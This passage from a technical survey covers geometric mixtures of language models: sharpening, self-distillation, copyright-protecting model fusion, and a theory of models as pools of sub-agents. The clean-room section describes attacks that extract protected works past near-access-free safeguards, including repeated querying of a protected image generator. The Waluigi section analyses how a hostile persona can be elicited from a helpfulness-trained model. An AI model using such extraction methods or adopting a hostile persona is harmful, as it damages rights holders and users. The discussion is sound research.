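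The two training studies use different models and also differ in how closely they follow the target. Power-RLOO minimises KL(π‖p_α) with no correction for length. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues lower the weight of finished answers by the average per-token loss of weight among unfinished ones, so stopping early brings no advantage. This changes the target and probably helps explain why their models did not collapse. Some of their models also needed a second loss term that keeps each next-token distribution close to the original model's at temperature ¼. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.75 points on MATH500.

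They also estimated the exponent that training had produced by fitting a line between the log-probabilities of the trained and untrained models. For a 1.5-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, the estimate was 2.02 on the student's own answers, about half the target of 4. Ordinary distillation, which copies the teacher's next-token distributions, gave 1.14. The study provides good evidence that partial sharpening helps, but it does not test the full power distribution. Talwar and colleagues found something similar on MATH500, where an exponent of 1.5 improved pass@k at large k and stronger sharpening reduced it.

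### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks mostly reweights answers the base model could already give. According to Karan and Du's summary of this work, trained models' reasoning is concentrated in text that is likely under the base model, and other researchers found that the base model solves more problems than the trained models when given enough attempts. Karan and Du found similar concentration on MATH500, where GRPO's answers clustered at the highest likelihoods under the base model, while power sampling's were more spread out.

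Huang, Block and colleagues formalized sharpening in 2024. As Talwar and colleagues describe it, the model's log-probability serves as the reward, and the ideal policy always gives the most likely response, as the power distribution does in the limit as α goes to infinity. Huang and colleagues found that this self-reward consistently improved on greedy decoding, which can miss the most likely whole response. Best-of-n needs about 1/p(y) draws to find a response y, so it takes many draws to reach the ideal policy when even the most likely response has a low probability. The approach also helps only if the model's most likely responses are correct more often than its other ones.

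KL-penalised reinforcement learning with a checker has a different optimum, which keeps the relative probabilities of correct answers unchanged. Where GRPO concentrates on a few likely solutions, the cause may be the training process, as in the earlier experiment where a model dropped one of two equally rewarded numbers. Shao and colleagues found that mathematical reasoning improved even when rewards were unrelated to correctness, which supports the view that the reward's information sometimes matters little. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues caution that their own main test model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is known to improve under such rewards.

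Their comparison with GRPO is also limited. Starting from Qwen3-8B, with the same small budget for both methods, their method scored 3.8 to 5.4 points higher on three mathematics tests, but each difference was less than two standard errors. In 39% of GRPO's groups of answers, every answer earned the same reward, so those groups provided no training signal. Applying their method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B after GRPO raised accuracy on MATH500 from 64.0% to 73.25%, so that GRPO run had left room for further sharpening.

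### Self-distillation and lost diversity

A model can also lose variety when training uses a checker and nobody intends to sharpen it. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, study a method in which a model acts as its own teacher. The student writes several solutions, and a checker identifies the correct ones. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, sees one correct solution s in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. If the teacher is fixed at the base model and training includes a KL penalty β, the optimal policy is

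π*(y) ∝ b(y) · exp( E_s[ log( b(y|s)/b(y) ) ] / (1+β) )

This is a geometric mixture of the base model, with exponent β/(1+β), and the base model prompted with each possible s, with exponents that sum to 1/(1+β). The exponents sum to 1 in total, but the mixture can still widen the gap between two correct solutions, because the more common one serves as the demonstration more often. A demonstration raises the probability of solutions that resemble it.

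Suppose one correct solution is twice as likely as another, and conditioning on either one as a demonstration triples its odds against the other. The more common solution is the demonstration two-thirds of the time, so at β = 0 its odds rise from 2 to 2 · 3^(1/3), or about 2.9. Updating the teacher to match the student and running a second round raises them to about 4.9.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared this self-distillation method with GRPO on science questions. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, single answers were correct 69.1% of the time with self-distillation and 62.0% with GRPO, but self-distillation produced at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on fewer questions (75.5%, compared with 84.0% for GRPO). For Qwen3-8B, the two methods were about equally accurate on single answers, and self-distillation again solved fewer questions within 16 attempts (78.7%, compared with 83.6%).

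They also trained a small model to find paths through graphs, where several routes were valid but some were easier. The self-distilled model did well on ordinary test graphs but failed on graphs where half of the usual valid routes were blocked. Demonstrations from other models, chosen to be more varied, did not restore the student's variety. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher entropy per token than the GRPO models, so this measure can miss a loss of distinct solutions.

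## Averaging two models to prevent copying of training text

Raising a model's distribution to a power above one favours its most likely texts, which can include passages the model memorised in training. Multiplying two models' distributions can make such passages less likely, because a passage that only one model has memorised gets a very low probability from the other. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) use this effect in a method meant to prevent copyright infringement, described in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*.

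The method splits the training data into two disjoint parts and trains one model on each, q_1 and q_2. If every protected work occurs in only one item of the data, at most one model was trained on it. The other is the "safe" model for that work and could reproduce it only by coincidence, with a probability that should shrink exponentially with the work's length.

### Near access-freeness

To prove copying in a US court, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Vyas and colleagues therefore compare a model with one that had no access. They call a model p k-near access-free on a prompt if, for every protected work C,

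Δ(p ‖ safe_C) ≤ k

Here safe_C is the safe model for C, and Δ is either the KL divergence or the maximum log-ratio, which is the largest value of log( p(y)/safe_C(y) ) over all responses. Each choice has its own rule for combining q_1 and q_2:

- **KL divergence:** p(y) = √( q_1(y) q_2(y) ) / Z
- **Maximum log-ratio:** p(y) = min( q_1(y), q_2(y) ) / Z

The KL rule is the geometric mixture with exponents ½ and ½. By the identity from the first section, the average of its divergences from the two models is −log Z, so

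KL(p‖q_1) + KL(p‖q_2) = −2 log Z

Neither divergence can be negative, so each is at most −2 log Z. When the models overlap almost completely, Z is close to 1 and p is close to both. At Z = 0.9, each divergence is at most 0.21 nats. For the minimum rule, Z is now the sum of the minima and p(y) is at most q_i(y)/Z, so the maximum log-ratio is at most −log Z.

Vyas and colleagues give an example in which each model outputs its own memorised text half the time and otherwise samples from a shared distribution q. If neither model can produce the other's text, both rules give exactly q, so the combined model never outputs either memorised text. A linear mixture would output one of the two texts half the time.

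### The probability of a single passage

Let S be the set of all responses that contain a certain passage. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the geometric mean satisfies

p(S) ≤ √( q_1(S) q_2(S) ) / Z

Suppose the passage has probability 0.2 under q_1, which has memorised it, and 10⁻¹² under q_2. The square root of the product is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.1 for the linear mixture. The minimum rule gives an even smaller value, at most 10⁻¹² before division by Z.

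Dividing by Z can undo this. If Z is 0.5, the bound only doubles. But Z is a sum over whole responses, and it shrinks with length when the models differ a little at every token. If each token contributes a factor of 0.97, Z is 0.048 after 100 tokens and 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ after 500. At 500 tokens the bound is above 1, so it no longer limits the probability.

The geometric mean can also recite a passage when q_1 almost always recites it, even if q_2 almost never does. Suppose q_2 still recites the passage with probability 10⁻¹², and the two models give all other responses the same relative probabilities. If q_1 recites 99.9% of the time, the geometric mean recites only 0.003% of the time. If q_1 gives another response only once in 10¹² tries, the geometric mean recites half the time. If q_1 always recites, so does the geometric mean, because the passage is the only response that both models can give.

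The KL version also bounds only an average over responses. In the example with 0.2 and 10⁻¹², and with Z near 1, the geometric mean makes the passage about 447,000 times as likely as q_2 does, but the passage is still so rare that this adds only about 0.000006 nats to the divergence. To bound the probability of events from the KL divergence alone, Vyas and colleagues must assume that the log-ratio stays close to its average, and a memorised passage is a likely exception. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound doesn't need this assumption because it uses the formula for p. If the maximum log-ratio is at most k, no response can be more than e^k times as likely as under the safe model.

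### The first language-model experiments

Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of GPT-style models on disjoint parts of C4, a collection of web text, and combined their next-token distributions. The table shows the cross-entropy loss, where lower is better, and the average k per token as a share of next-token entropy.

| Model size | Loss, single model | Loss, minimum | Loss, geometric mean | Average k, minimum | Average k, geometric mean |
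|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 3.87 | 3.78 | 3.70 | 13% | 4.5% |
| 350 million parameters | 3.20 | 3.16 | 3.13 | 7% | 1.7% |

Combining the models improved the loss slightly, as ensembles often do. Vyas and colleagues argue that the safe model's log-probability for a string falls by roughly the entropy with each token, while the combined model's can exceed it by only about k per token. Copying should then become exponentially less likely as the string gets longer. They concede that their assumptions will not strictly hold. The argument's weak point is its use of an average k, because copying happens on unusual prompts where one model recites training text and k is far higher. The language experiment did not measure copying.

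### The cost of sampling

Exact sampling from either rule is difficult, as it is for any whole-response mixture. Vyas and colleagues also propose rejection sampling, which draws complete responses from a model p, such as one trained on all the data. It keeps a response y only if log( p(y)/q_i(y) ) is at most a threshold for both safe models. The distribution of accepted responses is near access-free with k equal to the threshold plus log(1/ν), where ν is the fraction of responses that pass. In a test with a small image generator, they planted many copies of two pictures in the training data. The filter rejected 3.5% of the generated images, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy.

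To sample from the minimum rule's distribution, one can draw y from q_1 and accept it with probability min(1, q_2(y)/q_1(y)). This takes 1/Z attempts on average, or about four million if Z is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, found that a stricter threshold does not reliably lower k. With the threshold at 1, most prompts still had a k above 1, because k depends on how much the two safe models differ. They also estimated k for complete texts by averaging log(p/q_i) over samples from a fine-tuned GPT-2. This estimate grew roughly linearly with text length and fell when they raised the temperature, since flatter distributions overlap more.

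Taking the geometric mean token by token requires less computation than taking it over whole responses, but loses much of the protection. Suppose q_1 is reciting a passage and gives each next token probability 0.999, while q_2 gives it 0.1, and the models agree about everything else. The token-by-token mean continues the passage with probability 0.91 at each step, so it reproduces 20 tokens 16% of the time. The whole-response mean does so about twice in a billion responses, because its probability for each token also depends on how much the models disagree over the rest of the passage.

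### Weights that depend on the text so far

Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, keep the token-by-token procedure but let the exponents depend on the text already written. At each step, their method, CP-Fuse, chooses the next-token distribution p that minimises the larger of two numbers, one for each model:

KL(p‖q_i) + log( p(text so far) / q_i(text so far) )

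The solution is again a geometric mixture, proportional to q_1^α · q_2^β, with exponents found by grid search. If q_1 has given the text so far a much higher probability than q_2 has, the second term is larger for q_2, so the mixture moves towards q_2. Abad and colleagues prove that, in this case, either the text including the next token has the same expected log-probability under both models, or the next token is drawn from q_2 alone. This keeps one model from reciting a long passage unchecked.

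They tested this on deliberately overfitted models. For each dataset, they fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models for 50 epochs on separate halves of 3,000 examples, then prompted them with the beginnings of training examples. The table gives the average length, in characters, of exact matches in the worst 5% of outputs, for examples from the first half. MemFree is a filter that blocks any ten-token sequence that occurs in the training data.

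| Method | Python code | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on these examples | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 |
| Model trained on the other half | 43 | 42 | 26 |
| MemFree | 165 | 111 | 64 |
| Token-by-token geometric mean | 273 | 342 | 37 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 |

CP-Fuse copied almost as little as a model that never saw the examples. The token-by-token mean worked well on stories but poorly on code, where a plagiarism detector gave its output the maximum score of 1.00, compared with 0.03 for CP-Fuse. CP-Fuse lost little quality. It solved 47% of the problems in one programming benchmark, against 42% and 43% for the two overfitted models, and its stories were as fluent as theirs.

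Chen and colleagues had found the token-by-token mean effective against memorisation in a test where they repeated 600 training samples 40 times. The strength of memorisation may explain the difference, since the token-by-token mean fails when one model is nearly certain of the next token. Neither study used protected books, and Abad and colleagues built their two halves to be disjoint. In real collections, one work can appear in several items through quotations, excerpts and fan fiction. If a work appears in up to m items, the method of Vyas and colleagues needs m + 1 models, so that at least one has not seen it, and the KL bound grows to −(m + 1) log Z.

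### Staying near a model trained on licensed text

A developer can avoid splitting the data by using a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, pair such a model, s, with a stronger model m that may have memorised protected works. At each token they look for the distribution closest to m, in KL(p‖m), whose divergence KL(p‖s) stays within a budget. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, this means minimising KL(p‖m) + λ KL(p‖s), so the solution is

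p ∝ s^(λ/(1+λ)) · m^(1/(1+λ))

The algorithm adjusts λ until each token's divergence is within its budget. Any unused budget carries over to later tokens, and the starting budget is smaller if m appears to have memorised the prompt. Because the divergences of successive tokens add up, the total divergence of the response also has a known limit. He and colleagues report that their method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the strong and the safe model. With a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model and Llama 3.1 70B, generation took about 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone.

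This total may not guarantee much. A policy that always recites a passage has a divergence from s of −log s(passage), called the passage's surprisal. Vijayavallabh (2026) points out in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* that a budget at least as large as the surprisal therefore does not rule out such a policy. At He and colleagues' setting of 3 nats per token, a 200-token response has a budget of 600 nats, while the median 50-token excerpt from the protected books had a surprisal of about 160. The budget exceeded the surprisal of all 758 passages tested. At 0.5 nats per token, the budget would still allow the model to produce the median excerpt 63% of the time.

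The decoder may still prevent copying when its guarantee is too weak to rule it out. In Vijayavallabh's tests with models that had memorised the passages, substantial copying began only when the budget per token reached 0.88 to 1.17 times the passage's surprisal per token. At smaller budgets, language-model judges could hardly tell the decoder's answers from the safe model's.

Vijayavallabh's alternative draws n responses from the safe model and returns one, chosen by any scoring rule. As with best-of-n sampling, no response becomes more than n times as likely, so 64 draws raise a response's log probability by at most 4.2 nats, whatever its length. But the draws took 21.8 times as much computation as anchored decoding, which did better when both used the same amount. The method also cannot return an answer that the safe model would never write.

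### The clean-room critique

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that near access-free models can still enable verbatim copying. One construction needs only a single prompt that contains no protected text:

1. Take any training algorithm and add a lookup table that links the ideas of each training work, which copyright does not protect, to its full text.
2. Split the data and train two such models. Only q_1 has seen a certain work.
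3. Prompt with a description of the work's ideas. The table makes q_1 return the work with probability 1, while q_2 gives it a tiny but positive probability.
4. Take the minimum of the two models and rescale. The work is the only response with a positive probability under both, so the combined model always returns it.

The geometric mean fails in the same way. The construction is consistent with the theorem of Vyas and colleagues because their guarantee allows k to vary with the prompt. On this prompt, Z is tiny and k equals the work's surprisal under q_2.

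A second construction keeps k small for every prompt and uses many prompts instead. The safe model answers every prompt with a random bit. The near access-free model answers prompt j with a slight bias towards the j-th bit of the training data. With k at 0.1 bits, the right answer comes up 53.6% of the time, so the majority of 1,000 answers to the same prompt is right about 99% of the time. A user who knows nothing about the data can reconstruct all of it by repeating this for every position.

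Both constructions are artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in natural settings. Cohen also describes an experiment in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi repeatedly queried an image generator protected by a form of rejection sampling and kept the image most similar to a target. The probability of copying rose from 0.40% to 13.64% with the target's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with prompts optimised for the attack. Their sampler fixed the share of accepted images instead of the threshold, so the original guarantee does not apply directly.

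Cohen's own definition concerns what a user finally produces, after any number of prompts. It borrows the idea of a clean room from reverse engineering, where a team works from a description of a product without seeing the product. Here, each protected work has a clean room in which the same user works with a model trained on data that excludes that work and everything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, in every such clean room, the user copies the excluded work, or any other protected work outside the data, with probability at most β. A training algorithm is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user copies with probability at most κ when using the real model. Under mild assumptions, this definition rules out training algorithms that let a user who knows only a work's ideas extract protected text.

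Differential privacy, which limits how much any single training item can change the trained model, can satisfy the definition. It requires a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item derives from any protected work. If ε and δ are the privacy parameters and N is the number of protected works behind the data, Cohen proves that training is clean for

κ ≥ (e^ε N + 1) β + N δ

The factor N means that β must be very small. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, a user who accepts a 10% risk of copying needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Cohen gives 10⁻⁶ for this case, which is larger than the formula allows, and conjectures that a conscientious user can reach somewhere between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. Cohen thinks golden datasets of tens of thousands of items are feasible. That is enough to fine-tune a model but not to pretrain one. Neither the user nor anyone else can check whether the user is blameless.

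## Treating a model as a pool of sub-agents

The mixtures so far have combined separate models, or one model with different prompts. In a theoretical paper at ICML 2026, Lee and colleagues apply the formula in reverse. They start from a single model, treat it as a pool of several agents with different tendencies, and ask whether those agents benefit from the combination.

### Agents, welfare and the pool

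In this theory an agent i is a probability distribution P_i over a finite set of outcomes, with a positive probability for each. The idea comes from active inference, a theory in which an agent's goals are predictions and the agent acts to make them come true. For example, an agent that likes cats gives a high probability to observations of petting a cat. Agent i's utility for an outcome o is log P_i(o). Lee and colleagues justify this choice by pointing out that training maximises the log-probability a language model gives to its training text, so they take log-probability to be the utility that the network implicitly maximises.

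Welfare economics usually combines preferences by adding up individual utilities with weights. With non-negative weights β_i that sum to one, the composite agent's utility is

U(o) = Σ β_i log P_i(o)

The softmax turns this utility back into a distribution. As with logits, adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so the composite's distribution P is the logarithmic pool of its members' distributions.

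An agent's welfare under any distribution is the average of log P_i over the outcomes that distribution produces. The agent gains from joining if its welfare is higher under the pool than under its own distribution:

Δ_i = E_P[log P_i] − E_{P_i}[log P_i]

The second average is −H(P_i). For the first, write log P_i as log P − log(P/P_i). Averaging over P gives −H(P) − KL(P‖P_i), and therefore

Δ_i = H(P_i) − H(P) − KL(P‖P_i)

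A member gains only if the pool's entropy is lower than the member's by more than the pool's divergence from that member. For all members to gain, this must hold for each one separately. The pool of b and c in the first section fails this test for both members because its entropy is 1.23 nats, higher than each member's 1.14.

### Which groups can gain

With two outcomes, at least one member always loses. Suppose member i gives the first outcome probability x_i and the pool gives it x. The welfare gap then simplifies to

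Δ_i = (x − x_i) · log( x_i/(1−x_i) )

A member gains when the pool gives that member's preferred outcome more probability than the member does. But x always lies between the members' own values, so if both prefer the same outcome, the one with the stronger preference loses, and if they prefer different outcomes, both lose.

A linear mixture can't benefit every member either, however many outcomes there are. Averaging different distributions gives a higher entropy than the members have on average, which makes the weighted average of their gains negative, and the KL terms lower it further.

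A logarithmic pool over three or more outcomes can benefit every member. For example, two equally weighted members might have the distributions P_1 = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and P_2 = (0.90, 0.02, 0.08). They agree on the first outcome but disagree about which of the other two is more likely. Their pool is (0.918, 0.041, 0.041). Its entropy is 0.339 nats, compared with 0.375 for each member, and its divergence from each member is 0.020 nats. Each member's gain is the drop in entropy minus the divergence, or about 0.016 nats.

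| Members | Rule | Pool | Gain of first member (nats) | Gain of second member (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | Geometric | (0.786, 0.214) | −0.250 | 0.075 |
| (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.90, 0.02, 0.08) | Geometric | (0.918, 0.041, 0.041) | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.90, 0.02, 0.08) | Linear | (0.900, 0.050, 0.050) | −0.042 | −0.042 |
| (0.899, 0.100, 0.001) and (0.899, 0.001, 0.100) | Geometric | (0.978, 0.011, 0.011) | 0.129 | 0.129 |
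| b and c from the first section | Geometric | (0.095, 0.458, 0.284, 0.164) | −0.504 | −0.270 |

The fourth row follows the general construction in the proof by Lee and colleagues. Each of n members assigns nearly all its probability to a shared outcome, a small probability ε to its own private outcome, and ε^(n+1) to each other member's private outcome. The pool almost eliminates the private outcomes because all members but one assign each of them only ε^(n+1). The pool's entropy is lower than each member's by an amount of order ε log(1/ε), which for small ε exceeds the divergence, of order ε.

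For other groups, no positive weights make every agent better off. Suppose there are three outcomes and three agents, and each agent gives a different outcome probability 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each. With equal weights the pool is uniform and each agent loses 1.64 nats. Other positive weights don't help, because the pool always gives each agent's favourite outcome less probability than the agent does.

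### Splitting and copying members

Any distribution P with positive probabilities can be written as a pool in infinitely many ways. With equal weights, for example, one member can be any such distribution Q, and the other is then P²/Q, normalized. The pool formula alone therefore gives no information about what is inside a particular model. A decomposition is informative only if a further condition, such as a gain for every member, rules out most of the alternatives.

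Splitting a member into smaller ones that pool back to it leaves the overall pool unchanged, but a part can lose even if the original member gained. If one part gives an outcome almost no probability and the other part compensates, the first part's divergence from the pool can be arbitrarily large, which makes that part worse off. This limits a theory that is meant to apply at every scale.

The condition could instead be too easy to satisfy, for instance by copying one agent several times and changing each copy slightly. Lee and colleagues prove that this fails when the changes have a first-order effect on welfare, because the weighted sum of these effects is zero and so some are negative. Their claim that this rules out trivial duplication is too strong, because the theorem does not cover the case in which every first-order effect is zero. In the worked example, which falls under that case,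 the near-copies (0.918, 0.045, 0.037) and (0.918, 0.037, 0.045) both gain from pooling, though only about 0.0003 nats each.

### The Waluigi effect

Users of chat models have reported that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to draw out a hostile persona. People call this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous double of the video-game character Luigi. Lee and colleagues model it with a pool that includes a benevolent member, Luigi, and ask what happens to the other members' weights when Luigi's weight rises but the model's overall behaviour hardly changes.

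Define each member's profile as its log-probability minus the average under the pool:

v_i(o) = log P_i(o) − E_P[log P_i]

If the weights change by small amounts Δβ_i, the pool changes from P to P′ according to

log( P′(o)/P(o) ) ≈ Σ Δβ_i v_i(o)

A member is opposed to Luigi if its profile has a negative covariance with Luigi's under P, and aligned otherwise. Raising Luigi's weight shifts the pool along Luigi's profile. If the pool must stay nearly fixed, aligned members must lose weight or opposed members must gain it to cancel this shift.

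In a small example, a reply can be kind, neutral or hostile. Luigi gives these probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, Waluigi gives them 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and a third member gives each 1/3. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the pool is uniform. If Luigi's weight rises to 0.3, Waluigi's must also rise to 0.3 to keep the pool uniform, and the third member's falls to 0.4.

The extra weight on Waluigi is invisible at first because the output hasn't changed. Suppose a prompt then removes Luigi and the other two members keep their relative weights. The probability of a hostile reply would be 44%, compared with 39% under the original weights. The theorem doesn't describe how a prompt selects or removes a member, so it needs an added assumption about this before it bears on the reported effect.

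Whether Waluigi's weight must rise depends on where Luigi's extra weight comes from. Lee and colleagues consider a special case with a single opposed member, in which no aligned member loses weight and the pool moves less than Luigi's increase alone would move it. They conclude that the opposed member's weight must rise. But the weights sum to one, so if Luigi gains weight and no aligned member loses any, the opposed member must lose weight. These conditions therefore can't all hold at once. The paper's general inequality is still informative when Luigi's extra weight comes from members that are neutral towards Luigi, as in the example. If the pool contained a second, identical Luigi, the extra weight could come from it, and Waluigi's weight wouldn't need to change.

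### Bringing out a persona in order to suppress it

A second theorem concerns a set A of outcomes that a developer wants to prevent. For a small update, the change in their probability is approximately

P′(A) − P(A) ≈ Cov_P( log(P′/P), 1_A )

where 1_A is 1 for outcomes in A and 0 for the rest. The theorem compares two strategies with the same small KL budget. One only reinforces good behaviour. The other first brings out the opposed persona and then suppresses it, and this one achieves a strictly larger first-order reduction in P(A). Lee and colleagues infer that reinforcing Luigi alone needs a larger KL budget for the same result. The intuition seems to be that an update can push directly against a persona only once that persona is one of the available directions.

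The first-order assumption matters a great deal here. Within a budget of ε nats, no update can achieve a first-order reduction larger than

√( 2ε · P(A) · (1 − P(A)) )

For P(A) = 1% and ε = 0.001, the formula gives a plausible reduction of 0.45 percentage points. For P(A) equal to one in a million, it gives a reduction of about 45 times P(A), which is impossible. The approximation therefore holds only when the budget is far smaller than the probability of the bad outcomes, and the outcomes that worry developers most are often rare.

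For rare outcomes the KL budget is hardly an obstacle. Removing A and rescaling the rest uses −log(1 − P(A)) nats, or about one millionth of a nat in this case. The harder problem is finding the behaviour so that training can act on it. Drawing out a hostile persona might help with that, but this would be a different argument from the theorem's. Lee and colleagues call the analysis a theoretical baseline, and say that "persona" and "Waluigi" are heuristic names for components of the probability model.

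### Is log-probability a measure of welfare?

The justification from training reverses what is fixed and what varies. Training changes the model's distribution to fit a fixed text, while the welfare calculation varies the outcome under a fixed distribution. A forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance gets a better log score when it rains, but she doesn't necessarily want it to rain.

The paper's first theorem shows the difference because it allows an agent's beliefs and welfare to be unrelated. Suppose one agent is nearly certain of outcome A but prefers B, and another is nearly certain of B but prefers A. Their pool gives each outcome probability ½, so both agents gain even though there are only two outcomes. The impossibility result for two outcomes therefore depends on equating what an agent expects with what it values.

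The measure also rewards an agent for simply sharpening its distribution. An agent's welfare is highest when its most likely outcome happens every time, so sampling from its own distribution is suboptimal by this standard. In the worked example, each member gains 0.016 nats from pooling but would gain 0.25 nats by squaring its own distribution.

Adding entropy to welfare removes the anomaly, but then no agent can gain from joining a pool. The softmax step already implies an entropy term, since P_i is the distribution Q that maximises E_Q[log P_i] + H(Q). That sum equals −KL(Q‖P_i), which is zero at Q = P_i and negative everywhere else. Under this measure, the two members of the worked example lose 0.020 nats each. The possibility result therefore holds only if welfare leaves out the entropy term.

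Garrabrant (2022) defends expected logarithms in *Geometric Rationality*, a series of posts about techniques that tend to maximise the expected logarithm of some natural quantity, such as Nash bargaining and Kelly betting, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Maximising the average log-probability of outcomes fits this pattern. It resembles Nash bargaining more loosely, because Nash bargaining takes the logarithm of each party's expected utility, whereas the pool takes the logarithm of each outcome's probability before any averaging.

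### One token at a time

The theory describes a single step of generation, where the outcomes are the possible next tokens and the preceding text is fixed. A gain at every step does not guarantee a gain over the whole response.

Suppose the worked example describes the first token. After the shared first outcome, both members choose uniformly among ten continuations, and after either other outcome the continuation is practically certain. The members agree about every continuation, so neither gains or loses at the second step, given the first token. But the pool chooses the shared outcome 91.8% of the time instead of 90%, and each of the ten continuations that can follow it has a low log-probability. Over the whole response, each member therefore loses about 0.027 nats, despite gaining 0.016 at the first step. Mixing whole responses instead of tokens makes no difference here, because the members'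 continuations are identical.

### Evidence from trained models

A language model's last layer adds up contributions from its components, such as attention heads, to produce the logits. Any such sum corresponds to a product of distributions, so one can measure the welfare gap for a model's actual parts. *When Do Transformer Components Compose* (Ren, Lee and Kondor) computes the gap in Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B for single components, random groupings, and groupings found by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates. A grouping counts as feasible if no group in it has a negative gap.

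Random groupings were often feasible in Llama, rarely in Pythia and never in Gemma. The genetic algorithm found a feasible grouping in all but one of the settings with trained models. When Ren and colleagues scrambled the parameters while preserving their scale, feasible groupings became far scarcer under both methods in every setting, so the gap reflects something that training creates. The gap was stable when recomputed on held-out data, but whether a grouping carried over to a different body of text depended on the model and on how finely the model was divided.

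These results depend on how the logits are scaled. A plain sum of logits gives every contribution an exponent of 1, while the theory requires weights that sum to one. With n equally weighted contributions, each must therefore be multiplied by n before it is turned into a distribution, which changes the distribution's entropy and hence its gap. Ren and colleagues limit their claims to their stated conventions and leave open whether the gap reflects sub-agents or some more general coherence among a network's parts. Because the welfare measure strongly favors sharp distributions, general coherence is at least as plausible an explanation.
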